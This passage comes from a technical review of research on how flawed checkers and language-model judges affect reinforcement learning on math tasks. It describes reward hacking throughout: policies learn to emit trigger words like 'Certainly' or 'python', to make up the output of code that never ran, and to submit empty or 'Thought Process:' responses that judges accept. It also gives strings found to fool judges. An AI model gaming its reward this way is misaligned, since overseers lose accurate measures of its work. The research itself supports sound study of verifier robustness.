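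In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a checker to reject every response that a language detector classified as English. At first, almost no response earned a reward. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base then learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic improved after a delay. OLMo3-7B kept using English but inserted repeated English words that made the detector misclassify the text.

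In both cases the response still had to contain the correct answer, so the policies avoided false negatives without creating false positives. But OLMo's repeated words made its responses worse to read, which a score based only on final answers would not show.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The language experiment was part of a larger study by Egashira and colleagues, the most direct test of how systematic checker errors affect training. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker is easy to write for this task, so they could plant an error in the training reward and still measure the true reward at every step. The policy produced four responses to each of 64 problems per step, for 500 steps.

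The runs used DAPO, but the paper gives no KL coefficient in its text or table of training settings and refers readers to the released code for exact values. DAPO can include a KL term, so the paper does not disclose whether any of these runs used one.

The planted errors produced very different results. The scores below are the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

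| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, sampling temperature 1 | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact checker | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers containing `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
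| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The policies stopped using `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, and went on to learn the arithmetic. But the checker with the 10% tolerance was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. This left few groups with a mix of rewards to learn from, and progress stopped.

The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. Qwen learned to open with "Certainly!" and then work through the problem much as before. It could still solve 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with the exact checker. The score of 64.3 may overstate what Qwen learned in this run, because sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature, which favours its more probable responses, already raised its score to 53.3.

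The policy learned to write code along with the word "python". It had no way to run the code and made up the output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637. Adding "python" to an otherwise sound solution would have earned the same reward, but the policy already tended to write code when it used the word, and training reinforced the two together.

These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They didn't all hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect. It did worse with numeric tolerances. Training plateaued with a tolerance of 0.0001, which the cascade that Xin audited also used, and collapsed with every larger one.

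### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between triggers with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain it, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that response $y$ would get from the exact checker. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

In a group of four responses with one correct answer, the advantage is about +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. The trigger's conditional advantage is the mean advantage of the responses that contain it. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong response, this mean is about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, the mean is about −0.58. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in correct responses.

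To test this idea, they sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with the checker accepting any response that contained the phrase. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
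| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

When a rewarded phrase tends to appear in correct work, both become more common together, and training then stalls because almost every answer earns a reward. A phrase that tends to appear in poor work can disappear if it starts out rare, because the policy learns to solve the problems without it. If it starts out common, training may reinforce the poor work before correct answers take over. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the instructions from its prompt, which contained those words.

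Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. That product, calculated here from the published values, does not correctly rank these four runs. The run with the most negative product did worst, but the run with the next most negative did best, and the two with positive products fell in between. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which fits the results better. They tested no phrase with a starting frequency below 5%, so even their "rare" triggers are far more common than an exploit that appears once in a thousand responses.

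### A trigger that worked only half the time

In a further experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only some of the time. When it accepted 80% of them, Qwen's true reward began to collapse but recovered after about step 100, eventually reaching a lower level than with clean training. When it accepted 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with an exact checker.

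Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. But that advantage depends only on the exact checker's verdicts, so it would not change with how often the faulty checker accepts the trigger. A simpler explanation is that the exploit no longer gets as much reward as a correct answer. When the faulty checker accepts the trigger 100% of the time, a wrong response with "python" gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct response. At 50%, the wrong response gets 0.5 on average.

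This difference explains why training should eventually favour correct answers, but not why the exploit failed to spread at the start. Qwen was then right only about a fifth of the time, so an average reward of 0.5 was still more than it usually earned. Perhaps the smaller early gain slowed the spread of the coding habit enough for Qwen's accuracy to improve first.

### Exploitability and error rate

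The main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's survey is that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. The arithmetic runs strongly support this. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while the "python" rule lowered it by 85. Narrowing an error can even make it more harmful. When Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of the tolerance interval on one side of the correct value, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo.

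The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from this same study, so its support is not entirely independent. It applies the distinction to checkers whose errors nobody planted, but 44 of the 46 training studies it covers used a Qwen model. For rule-based mathematics checkers, the evidence of collapse comes mainly from planted rules, and an ordinary answer matcher has no rule that accepts any response containing a particular word.

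Occasional use of an exact checker helped, but the benefit depended on the error. With an exact check every ten steps, most of the errors that had caused training to plateau only delayed it. Preventing the "python" collapse required an exact check every two steps. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### What the starting frequencies imply for a KL penalty

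Egashira and colleagues do not report how often the untrained models wrote "python" or "Certainly", but the break-even β can be roughly estimated from the size of the runs. At 256 responses per step, 500 steps produce 128,000 responses. For an exploit that the starting policy would produce once in that many responses, the earlier formula gives a break-even β of 1/ln(128,000), or about 0.085, and more common exploits need a larger β. A coefficient of 0.04 or 0.001 would have been too small for the KL penalty to outweigh the reward from either trigger, unless the trigger was initially so rare that the policy would probably never have sampled it.

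The penalised optimum preserves the ratio of exploits to correct answers only when both earn the same reward. The trigger that worked half the time, however, earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earns 1, so the formula multiplies the ratio by $e^{-0.5/\beta}$. At β = 0.04, exploits become about 270,000 times rarer relative to correct answers. This reduction comes from the gap in reward, and a smaller β would make it larger.

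For problems a model already solves some of the time, the starting ratio matters more than the break-even value. OLMo began with 16.2% of its answers correct, and "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of its responses. If every problem matched these averages and every response with the phrase were wrong, a small KL penalty would leave about 56% of accepted responses correct at the optimum, whereas the actual run ended at 2%. The same calculation for "let me verify" gives 73%, whereas the actual run reached 89%. By this estimate, a penalty could have preserved some accuracy in the first run and lowered it in the second.

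The 56% figure is probably too high, because the problems were not equally hard. If they had been, OLMo would have solved about 94% of them at least once in 16 attempts, but it solved only 75.8%. On the problems it almost never solved, nearly all accepted responses would use the phrase even with the penalty.

The simple drift equation for training without a penalty doesn't predict the collapse either, because correct answers started ahead of the exploit on average. The collapse is plausibly due to the shared-parameter effect that Li and colleagues saw in their multiplication experiments. Repeating the prompt earned the reward on every problem, while each sum needed its own correct answer.

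## Language-model judges that accepted empty or formulaic answers

The collapses in the arithmetic runs came from rules that researchers had deliberately put in the checker, but language-model judges have comparable flaws that are unintentional. Many accept a response that contains only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and some accept an empty response. Policies trained against such judges have learned to write these responses instead of solutions.

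### Why developers turned to model-based verifiers

It is hard to write a rule that treats 0.5π and 90° as the same angle, or that accepts "3 hours" when the stored answer is "180 minutes". Both examples come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. The paper tested three widely used rule-based matchers on responses from a strong reasoning model. On Skywork-OR1, a difficult mathematics dataset, the share of correct answers they accepted dropped to 78%. The matchers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers, so a matcher may become less reliable as training improves the model.

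A language model can read an answer in context and recognise such equivalents. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers on VerifyBench, which tests whether verifiers reach the right verdict. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Math-Verify. Their scores were closer on a harder version of the benchmark, at 78.3% and 76.0%.

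The exchange can also go badly. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Here the language model accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. If its errors were random, it would still accept correct answers about 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and Rad and colleagues' theory would predict slower learning but no collapse. That prediction fails when the errors depend on how a response is worded.

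### A policy that answered "Thought Process:"

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection gathered from the web. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with a reference answer and assigned the reward. The run used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than GRPO, and made one pass through the data with four responses per question, about 120,000 in all.

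During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with just "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the model's responses.

This run had a KL penalty with an initial coefficient of 0.01. As the responses shrank, divergence from the starting model rose sharply and the penalty grew, but not enough to stop the shrinking. Without a matched run at another coefficient, this shows only that 0.01 was too small. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the starting model wrote such a response.

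The same judge reached 94.3% on VerifyBench. High accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence that a judge will reject a response consisting only of two words and a colon.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten short strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each string as the entire response to questions from five datasets. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Acceptance rates varied widely. For example, Claude accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a competition dataset, but on none of the questions in a broader set of school subjects. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

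Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty or formulaic answers than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the question itself and compares the reference answer with its own solution, overlooking the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%, which supports their explanation for mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must have led the judge to accept such answers there.

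### A more accurate verifier that a policy exploited

Huang and colleagues gave the language model a smaller role in their hybrid verifier, where it re-examines only the responses that a rule has rejected. This recovers correct answers that the rule missed, but the language model's false positives still earn the reward because a response needs to pass only one of the two checks.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a mathematics dataset. With a rule-based check alone, the policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0. Adding an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a second check raised it to 57.3.

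Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model of this size to judge answers. On responses that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy still learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that the training reward diverged near step 450 from the scores that GPT-4o, used as an oracle, separately gave the same responses. The run's best checkpoint reached only 55.6, so it lost most of the benefit of the second check.

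Fine-tuning may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues also added the original question to the prompt for their trained verifiers, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges accept far more empty strings when the prompt includes the question.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning first, and found no sign that the policy exploited it. Such verifiers also resisted empty characters and garbled text better than generative ones, which reason before the verdict. But skipping the reasoning can't be enough by itself, since the general-purpose judges that accepted Zhao and colleagues' strings also answered only YES or NO. Training on verdicts probably also matters. Untuned Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the strings on average, while a version fine-tuned as a judge accepted 1.1%.

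The setup section for these runs lists GRPO but no KL coefficient and leaves further settings to an appendix, so the runs can't be counted here as trained without the penalty.

### Seeds that drifted to empty responses

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated their training runs with ten random seeds, which gives a better idea of how often this kind of failure happens. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered Yes or No. Each run used GRPO on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, with four responses to each of four problems per step, or 8,000 responses per run.

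Five of the ten seeds collapsed, but the threshold for a collapse was only 200 false positives, or 2.5% of the responses. The mean was 655 false positives per seed and the median was 168, so a few extreme seeds account for most of the total. False positives were similarly concentrated in a second set of runs on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Three of those ten seeds passed the threshold, with 236, 275, and 5,629 false positives. By the end, responses from the seed with 5,629 averaged zero words.

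Across both datasets, 88% of the false positives were empty responses. Others imitated a chat transcript, for example by repeating "You are a helpful assistant". Gupta and Joshi estimate that empty responses took about 170 steps to become locked in.

On MATH, three seeds of a 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. Li, Wu and Liu conclude that a stronger policy relies less on exploiting the judge. However, these counts are close to the smaller policy's median, and three seeds could easily have missed the rare extreme outcome.

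The main text doesn't report a KL coefficient for these runs or how often the untrained policy left its response empty. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴, 500 times the rate in *DAPO*. The runs trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that usually tolerates higher rates, but the high rate may still have made extreme outcomes more likely.

### Fixed tests did not predict which judges failed

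Li, Wu and Liu also searched for strings that fool a judge, without training a policy. A judge that answers Yes or No assigns each word a score $z$, and its verdict depends on the difference

$$F=z_{\mathrm{No}}-z_{\mathrm{Yes}}.$$

The judge accepts when $F$ is negative. To find strings the judge would accept, Li, Wu and Liu gave a language model a question and a cue for a solution, and collected its most likely continuations of up to seven tokens. They submitted each continuation as a complete response and kept those that made $F$ negative. On MATH, at least one of these strings worked against Qwen3-30B on every problem tested, and the word "Okay" followed by a comma worked on 85%.

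These are worst-case figures, because the string replaces the whole response. When Li, Wu and Liu appended the strings to wrong solutions instead, judges based on Qwen and Gemma accepted at most 23%. Omni-Judge, a Llama-based judge fine-tuned for mathematics, accepted 58%.

Neither the size of the effect nor the ranking of judges carried over to training:

| Judge | MATH problems on which at least one string worked | Result when used as the reward |
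|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 seeds collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | no collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 seeds collapsed |

Omni-Judge was mainly vulnerable to text that imitates the control markers in a chat transcript. The small policy never wrote such text on its own, and the judge rejected the policy's empty responses, so training had no exploit to reinforce.

General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When a response was cut off before reaching an answer, the verifier generated an answer in its own reasoning and accepted the response. About half of the 8,000 responses per seed were false positives. Untrained policies often reach the length limit before answering, so this exploit was probably common from the start of training.

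The 0% for General-Verifier is also questionable. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems, but when Li, Wu and Liu tested it on MATH, it accepted none of Zhao and colleagues' ten strings. The two groups probably read its verdicts differently.

### How one string takes over

Suppose the judge accepts the same short string on every problem. On a hard problem, a group of four responses might contain three failed attempts and one copy of the string. The string then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58.

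Even on easier problems, the string never gets a lower advantage than an attempt to solve the problem in the same group. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one failed attempt and the string. The string and the correct solutions each get +0.58, and the failed attempt gets −1.73, so the three attempts to solve the problem average −0.19. If every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero.

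Training on hard problems reinforces the string most strongly, and shared parameters can then spread it to easy problems, as in the multiplication experiments of Li, Pandey and Chen. For the judge runs, this spread is still only inferred from the update rule.

GRPO's original formula further reinforces short exploits because it averages each response's contribution over its tokens. A response consisting only of an end marker puts its whole advantage on that one token, while each token in a correct 200-token solution gets one two-hundredth of the weight.

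Once the string fills nearly every group, the rewards no longer change the policy, which would explain why collapsed runs don't return to solving problems.

### Rare at the start but accepted everywhere

The strings that Li, Wu and Liu found had perplexities between about 1 and 100. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of about one in 1,000. A seven-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of one in 10¹⁴, which is too low for any training run to sample it. These probabilities come from the model used in the search, so they only roughly indicate how often a policy would produce the strings at the start of training.

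If a policy initially writes a string in one of every 1,000 responses, the one-prompt formula predicts that the string will appear in few of the accepted responses on easy problems, about 0.5% in the earlier example. But Zhao and colleagues' policy wrote an opening phrase on almost every question. The formula assumes that the policy can choose separately for each prompt and can turn an occasional success into a reliable one, but a real model may not be able to do either.

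A cruder calculation goes to the other extreme and gives the policy one choice for all prompts. It either writes the string or attempts the problem, with the same probability everywhere, and the quality of its attempts never changes. Let $f$ be the string's starting frequency, $a$ the share of prompts on which the judge accepts it, and $P$ the share of attempts that the judge accepts. Without a KL penalty, the string gains ground whenever $a$ is greater than $P$, no matter how rare it was, as long as the policy samples it. With a penalty, the string's final share $s$ at the optimum satisfies

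$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{f}{1-f}\,e^{(a-P)/\beta}.$$

The acceptance rate in Zhao and colleagues' run suggests $a=0.9$. If the judge accepts 40% of honest attempts, an assumed figure, the string's final share would be:

| β | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in 100,000 | Starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.04 | 99.6% | 73% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

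This calculation predicts the collapse of a run with β = 0.01. At that setting, the string would stay below half of the responses only if its starting frequency were lower than about one in 5 × 10²¹. Keeping it below half would require a β of about 0.07 if it started at one in 1,000, or about 0.04 if it started at one in 120,000.

These thresholds are probably too low. A policy that can recognise hard problems can use the string only on those, where honest attempts get almost no reward and the gap in reward is close to 0.9. The threshold for a string with an initial probability of one in 1,000 is then about 0.13. Zhao and colleagues also normalised the rewards, which can change their weight relative to the penalty. A direct test would compare the same run with and without a KL penalty, as Ackermann and colleagues did in their judge experiment.

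The string's rarity does give the policy time to improve. If the policy's honest pass rate rises above $a$ before the string becomes common, the string should disappear. Few policies would manage this on difficult problems against a judge that accepts the string 90% of the time, but it would be far easier against a repaired judge with a much lower $a$.

### Repairs and what survived them

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably reduce its acceptance of empty and formulaic responses. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

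Filtering out suspicious text does not stop exploits that use ordinary words. Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained special symbols, chat markers or words such as "answer". The share of problems on which at least one remaining string fooled the judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge. It fell only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, because ordinary words also fooled that judge.

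Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined set. The smaller judge accepted the ten test strings only 0.1% of the time, although none of them appeared in its training data, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against this judge. When Li, Wu and Liu tried their own strings on a Master-RM, it accepted at least one of them on 9.6% of MATH problems.

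Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers. The other half included ordinary wrong answers and strings from their search, both alone and inside plausible solutions. They then repeated the policy training. On MATH, mean false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the ten seeds collapsed. On GSM8K, the mean fell from 665 to 27, again with no collapses. Across both datasets, accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74, even though this exploit had come from policy training rather than the search.

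A new search with a different random seed found 3,954 strings that were not in the first pool. The repaired judge still wrongly accepted at least one of them on 13% of MATH problems, so no single string from this set could work on more than 13%. By the shared-choice calculation, such a string would spread only if the policy's pass rate were below 13%. This may be why the repair held in these runs, where about 19% of responses were correct by a rough automatic check. The same judge could therefore be less safe on a dataset that the policy can hardly solve.

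Some policies stopped writing solutions even with the repaired judge. Two of the ten MATH seeds ended with responses averaging under 30 words, and one GSM8K seed ended at zero words. That GSM8K seed had only 68 false positives in the whole run, so false rewards can't easily explain its collapse, and part of the drift towards empty responses may come from unstable training.

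## Random and wrong rewards that still raised Qwen's mathematics scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, regardless of whether its answers were correct, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers have proposed three explanations: a bias in GRPO's clipping, memorised test problems, and the strength of the starting model. Experiments from 2026 suggest that none of them fully explains the gain.

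### The rewards and the gains

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR and changed only the rule that assigned each response a reward of 0 or 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. These were the gains after 300 steps:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
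| One-shot | the correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | the most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, so differences of a few points between rewards mean little. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author gave earlier figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

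The gains were smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was released after the training data cutoff of every model in the study, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The competition has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra problem.

The result mostly did not hold when Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative ones. Spurious rewards barely changed these two model families or made them worse. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, and it gained only 4.9 points on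 AMC, another set of competition problems.

Gupta and Joshi cite a separate experiment that fits this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, but it learned nothing at 50%, where correct answers no longer receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average.

### Code that never ran

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Responses containing code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code gradually rose to 95.6%.

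Shao and colleagues then rewarded the model for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps it wrote code in more than 99% of its answers, and its score rose. A similar rule had destroyed accuracy in the arithmetic runs of Egashira and colleagues, where the rewarded word tended to appear alongside bad work. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model, resembles those arithmetic models. It wrote code in 98.0% of its responses, but scored only 21.0% on those, compared with 40.0% on responses without code. A format reward alone lowered its score, but a format reward that also required the response to avoid Python raised it by 8.9 points.

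The switch to code can't explain the whole gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If responses with and without code had kept their original accuracy, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of only 11.5 points. Shao and colleagues also added the "no Python" condition to the incorrect and ground-truth rewards, and tested the format reward with that condition on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, and the ground-truth reward still raised the score. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also reduced other faults, such as repetition.

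The starting score was also unusually easy to improve. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reported that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the coin flip added. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered what the model could already do without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a baseline that needs no training, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

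### A random reward has no average direction

Suppose every response receives a reward of 1 with probability γ, whatever it contains. All the responses in a group then have the same expected advantage. Since the advantages in a group always sum to zero, that expected value must be zero:

$$\mathbb E[\hat A_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_G]=0 .$$

Without clipping or a KL term, the gradient of the GRPO objective is

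$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal J=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\mathbb E[\hat A_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_G]\,\nabla_\theta r_{i,t}\right]=0 .$$

This step assumes that a group's own rewards have not yet affected the ratios $r_{i,t}$. That holds if training uses each group for only one update, even when earlier updates on other prompts in the batch have moved the ratios away from 1.

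The result rules out the explanation that random rewards help because most rewarded responses happen to be correct or contain code. The same would be true of most penalised responses, so the effects of the rewards and penalties would cancel on average.

Individual updates are still not zero. Each pushes the policy in a random direction, so the policy wanders. Shao and colleagues found gains for γ = 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001, after an initial period of wandering. At γ = 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any reward. At γ = 0, all rewards are equal, and the policy did not change.

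### How clipping favours likely tokens

Clipping breaks this balance because it cancels only positive advantages when a token's ratio is above 1 + ε, and only negative ones when the ratio is below 1 − ε. Averaging over random rewards, the coefficient on $\nabla_\theta r_{i,t}$ is

$$\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } r_{i,t}<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le r_{i,t}\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if } r_{i,t}>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}\qquad \mu=\mathbb E[\max(\hat A_i,0)] .$$

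Clipping therefore pushes a token back towards its allowed range, and the range treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. With ε = 0.2:

| | Token at 0.9 | Token at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| Upper limit | 1.08, which no probability can reach | 0.024 |
| Average push after a large fall | upwards | upwards |
| Average push after a large rise | none | downwards |

If chance updates raise the unlikely token's probability to 0.03, the average update then lowers it, but no such correction applies when they raise the likely token's probability to 0.99. The likely token can only be corrected upwards, so over many batches the policy should tend to concentrate on what it already did most often.

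Most of this effect probably comes from limiting how much rare tokens can rise in probability. The likely token must lose about 1.25 in log-odds to reach its lower limit, and few single batches would cause a drop that large. The rare token needs to gain only 0.19 to reach its upper limit. On a logarithmic scale, the rare token is also slightly closer to its upper limit than to its lower one (0.18 against 0.22), so random movements should hit the upper limit more often.

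*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the upper limit lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, while the lower limit raises it. *DAPO*'s upper range of 0.28 puts the upper limit further away than the lower one, which is at 0.25 on the same scale, so this setting might weaken or even reverse the bias for rare tokens.

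Making a model's likely behaviour even more common raises its score only when that behaviour works better than the alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually wrote code, which worked well. OLMo2-7B-SFT also usually wrote code, but doing so hurt its performance.

### Tests with clipping removed

Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in the software in one run, and in two others they made only one update per batch, which removed clipping by keeping the ratio at 1. Over 650 steps, the model trained with clipping wrote more code and scored higher, but the models trained without it did not show the same pattern. With other seeds, scores without clipping rose or fell by chance, and slides accompanying *Spurious Rewards* report little or no improvement on average. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision made clipping bias the main explanation.

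*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, data and hyperparameters and got a different result. Some runs with clipping declined, and runs without it often improved. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It reduced the policy's entropy, and entropy grew without it, but scores could improve in either case.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only their sizes, not their directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, and over 10,000 independent responses its average would shrink about a hundredfold. A correction that consistently favours likely tokens would not shrink, so even a small bias could matter over a long run.

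The runs show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, but they are too few and too variable to show that it has no effect on average. Unclipped runs can improve even when the expected gradient is zero. A model's score is not a linear function of its parameters, so random parameter changes that average to zero can still change the average score.

### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 benchmark, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.60% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't establish that random rewards worked by bringing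 out the memorised answers.

To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems and validated on 300, separately for five-step and ten-step calculations. Because exact answers had many decimal places, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable improvements on five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared as the problems approached ten steps. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising correct ones made performance collapse.

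Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination rather than mathematical ability explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems were also harder for the model. A typical token in its ten-step solutions had a probability of about 0.5, and according to their own clipping analysis, random rewards barely raise or lower the probability of such tokens. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of the model's confidence.

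Chen and colleagues trained the same contaminated Qwen model with random rewards on difficult past AIME problems, and its validation accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Contamination alone is evidently not enough for random rewards to raise accuracy.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already usually right. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. They define damage as the total advantage that correct responses would get from an exact checker, before division by the standard deviation, minus what they get from the coin flip. Its expected value and variance are

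$$\mathbb E[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

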